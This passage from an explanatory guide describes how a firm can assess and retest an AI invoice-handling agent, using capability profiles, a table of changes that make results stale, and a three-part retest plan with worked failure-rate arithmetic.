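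Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all 18 work activities, and the systems ranked in almost the same order on each. The method was therefore better at distinguishing between systems than at its main purpose, showing which tasks to give each one. Employees gave similar weights to most activities, which partly explains the result.

The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose true capabilities they knew. Estimated levels correlated with true levels at 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the capability. But the researchers generated the simulated answers with the same statistical model they used to analyze them, so the result shows only that the calculations work if the model is right. They did not compare the scores with success on real work. When they checked the survey, they found that employees from partner companies and people recruited online gave similar weights to the capabilities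 each activity needs.

Prunty and colleagues state that the scores "do not replace piloting". The scores can be used to compare systems but not to estimate the probability of success, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it a task requires. The scores are also for models on their own, and a scaffold can supply memory or planning that a model lacks. The questions were mostly text and involved little tool use or long-term planning.

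The two discarded capabilities are a further problem for the invoice firm. An agent that handles a change of bank details has to remember to phone the supplier before it edits the record, which takes prospective memory. The profiles could still help the firm decide which new work to sample first. They are also easy to update, since a new model needs new test results but the employees' ratings can stay the same.

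### What makes a result out of date

A test result applies to one agent doing one kind of work under particular conditions. Several changes can make it unreliable:

| What changes | Example at the invoice firm | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor switches to a newer or cheaper model | Retest every type of query before the switch |
| Instructions | A manager adds a rule about late fees | Retest every type, since the agent may apply the rule too widely |
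| Tools | A new ledger search returns fewer results | Retest the queries that use it |
| Permissions | The agent may now edit suppliers' records | Repeat the test with the new rights in a copy of the ledger |
| Human review | Clerks stop reading replies before they go out | Require the stricter pass mark for working alone |
| Incoming cases | A large new supplier sends scanned invoices | Draw new tasks from the recent cases |
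| Secrecy of the tasks | The vendor has seen the test queries | Replace them |

People may overlook the end of human review as a change because the software stays the same. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic workloads break assumptions about software testing. Here's how to cope* (2026), guest columnist M. Touheed argues that people in a pilot quietly notice bad results and try again, so the same workflow behaves differently when it runs 400 times overnight with nobody watching. Touheed offers no data, but sensibly advises listing everything the people were doing and assigning each job to a check or a system before removing the people.

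A shift in incoming cases doesn't always require a new test. Suppose contract disputes rise from 8% to 16% of the firm's queries, while price checks fall from 50% to 42%. If the agent's failure rate on each type of query stays the same, the firm can calculate from its existing results that the overall failure rate will rise from 9.7% to 12.5%. If the disputes themselves have changed, perhaps because the firm rewrote its contracts, the firm needs to test the agent on new tasks.

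In November 2026, seven technology leaders discussed the AI challenges they expected in 2027, and their advice included retesting when models change (Murphy, 2026, *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*). Companies rarely publish an agent's failure rate from before and after an update, so the evidence for this advice comes mostly from comparisons of models. On Artificial Analysis's test of office documents, for example, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than the model it replaced. Prunty and colleagues found that the Gemini 3 models' advantage over older systems lay mainly in planning and control, with much smaller differences in language and knowledge.

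Such uneven progress can hurt a firm even when the average improves. Suppose an update raises the invoice agent's success rate on disputes from 60% to 80% but lowers it on price checks from 95% to 93%. The failure rate across all queries would fall from 9.7% to 9.1%. But the firm's clerks still handle disputes, so the firm wouldn't benefit from that improvement. Failures on price checks, which it has delegated to the agent, would rise from 300 to 420 a year.

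### A retest plan for the invoice agent

The firm can combine three kinds of test, each of which covers a weakness in the others.

| Part | Size | When | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | The original 60 tasks | Before each planned change | A difference between the old and new versions |
| Fresh tasks | 30 from the three delegated types | Before each planned change, and every quarter | Whether the agent is still good enough on current work |
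| Live sample | 20 replies a week | Every week | Unannounced changes and new kinds of case |

The core includes disputes and bank-detail requests, because an update might make the agent good enough to help with them. Both versions should work in the same frozen copy of the ledger, and one clerk should mark their replies in mixed order without knowing which version wrote each one. Suppose the new version fails eight tasks that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time. The firm shouldn't reduce the core to tasks the agent once failed, because some of those failures were bad luck, and a second run would look like an improvement even if nothing had changed.

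The core becomes less trustworthy with age because the vendor may tune the agent to its tasks, and because those tasks gradually stop resembling the firm's current work. If the score on the core keeps rising while the score on fresh tasks stays flat, the firm should suspect one of these problems and retire the core.

The firm should draw the fresh tasks at random from recent queries of the three types the agent handles. The first ones could come from the 60 queries the firm kept secret. Preparing and marking 30 tasks takes about 25 hours. If the firm allows up to three failures, an unchanged agent with a failure rate of 6.3% will pass about 88% of the time, and one at the break-even rate of 18.4% will pass about 17% of the time.

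With four retests a year, however, an unchanged agent would have about a 39% chance of failing at least one. The firm should therefore follow a failed retest with a larger one, whose size it has set in advance, and keep the old version in service in the meantime. This works only if the contract requires the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version available for a few weeks.

Vendors may also change something without notice, so the firm needs the weekly live sample. A second clerk marks 20 of the agent's drafts, chosen at random, without seeing the reviewer's decisions. This takes a little over three hours. If the firm investigates whenever four or more of the 20 are bad, an unchanged agent will cause fewer than two false alarms a year. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, the firm has a 59% chance of noticing in the first week and an 83% chance within two weeks. A small rise could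 go unnoticed for months, so the firm should also add up the results each quarter.

The live sample can supply tasks for later tests if the firm saves the records as they stood when each query arrived. The sample also shows whether the mix of queries has changed. Agent failures that suppliers or clerks happen to report belong in the separate set of hard cases, not in the main task pool.
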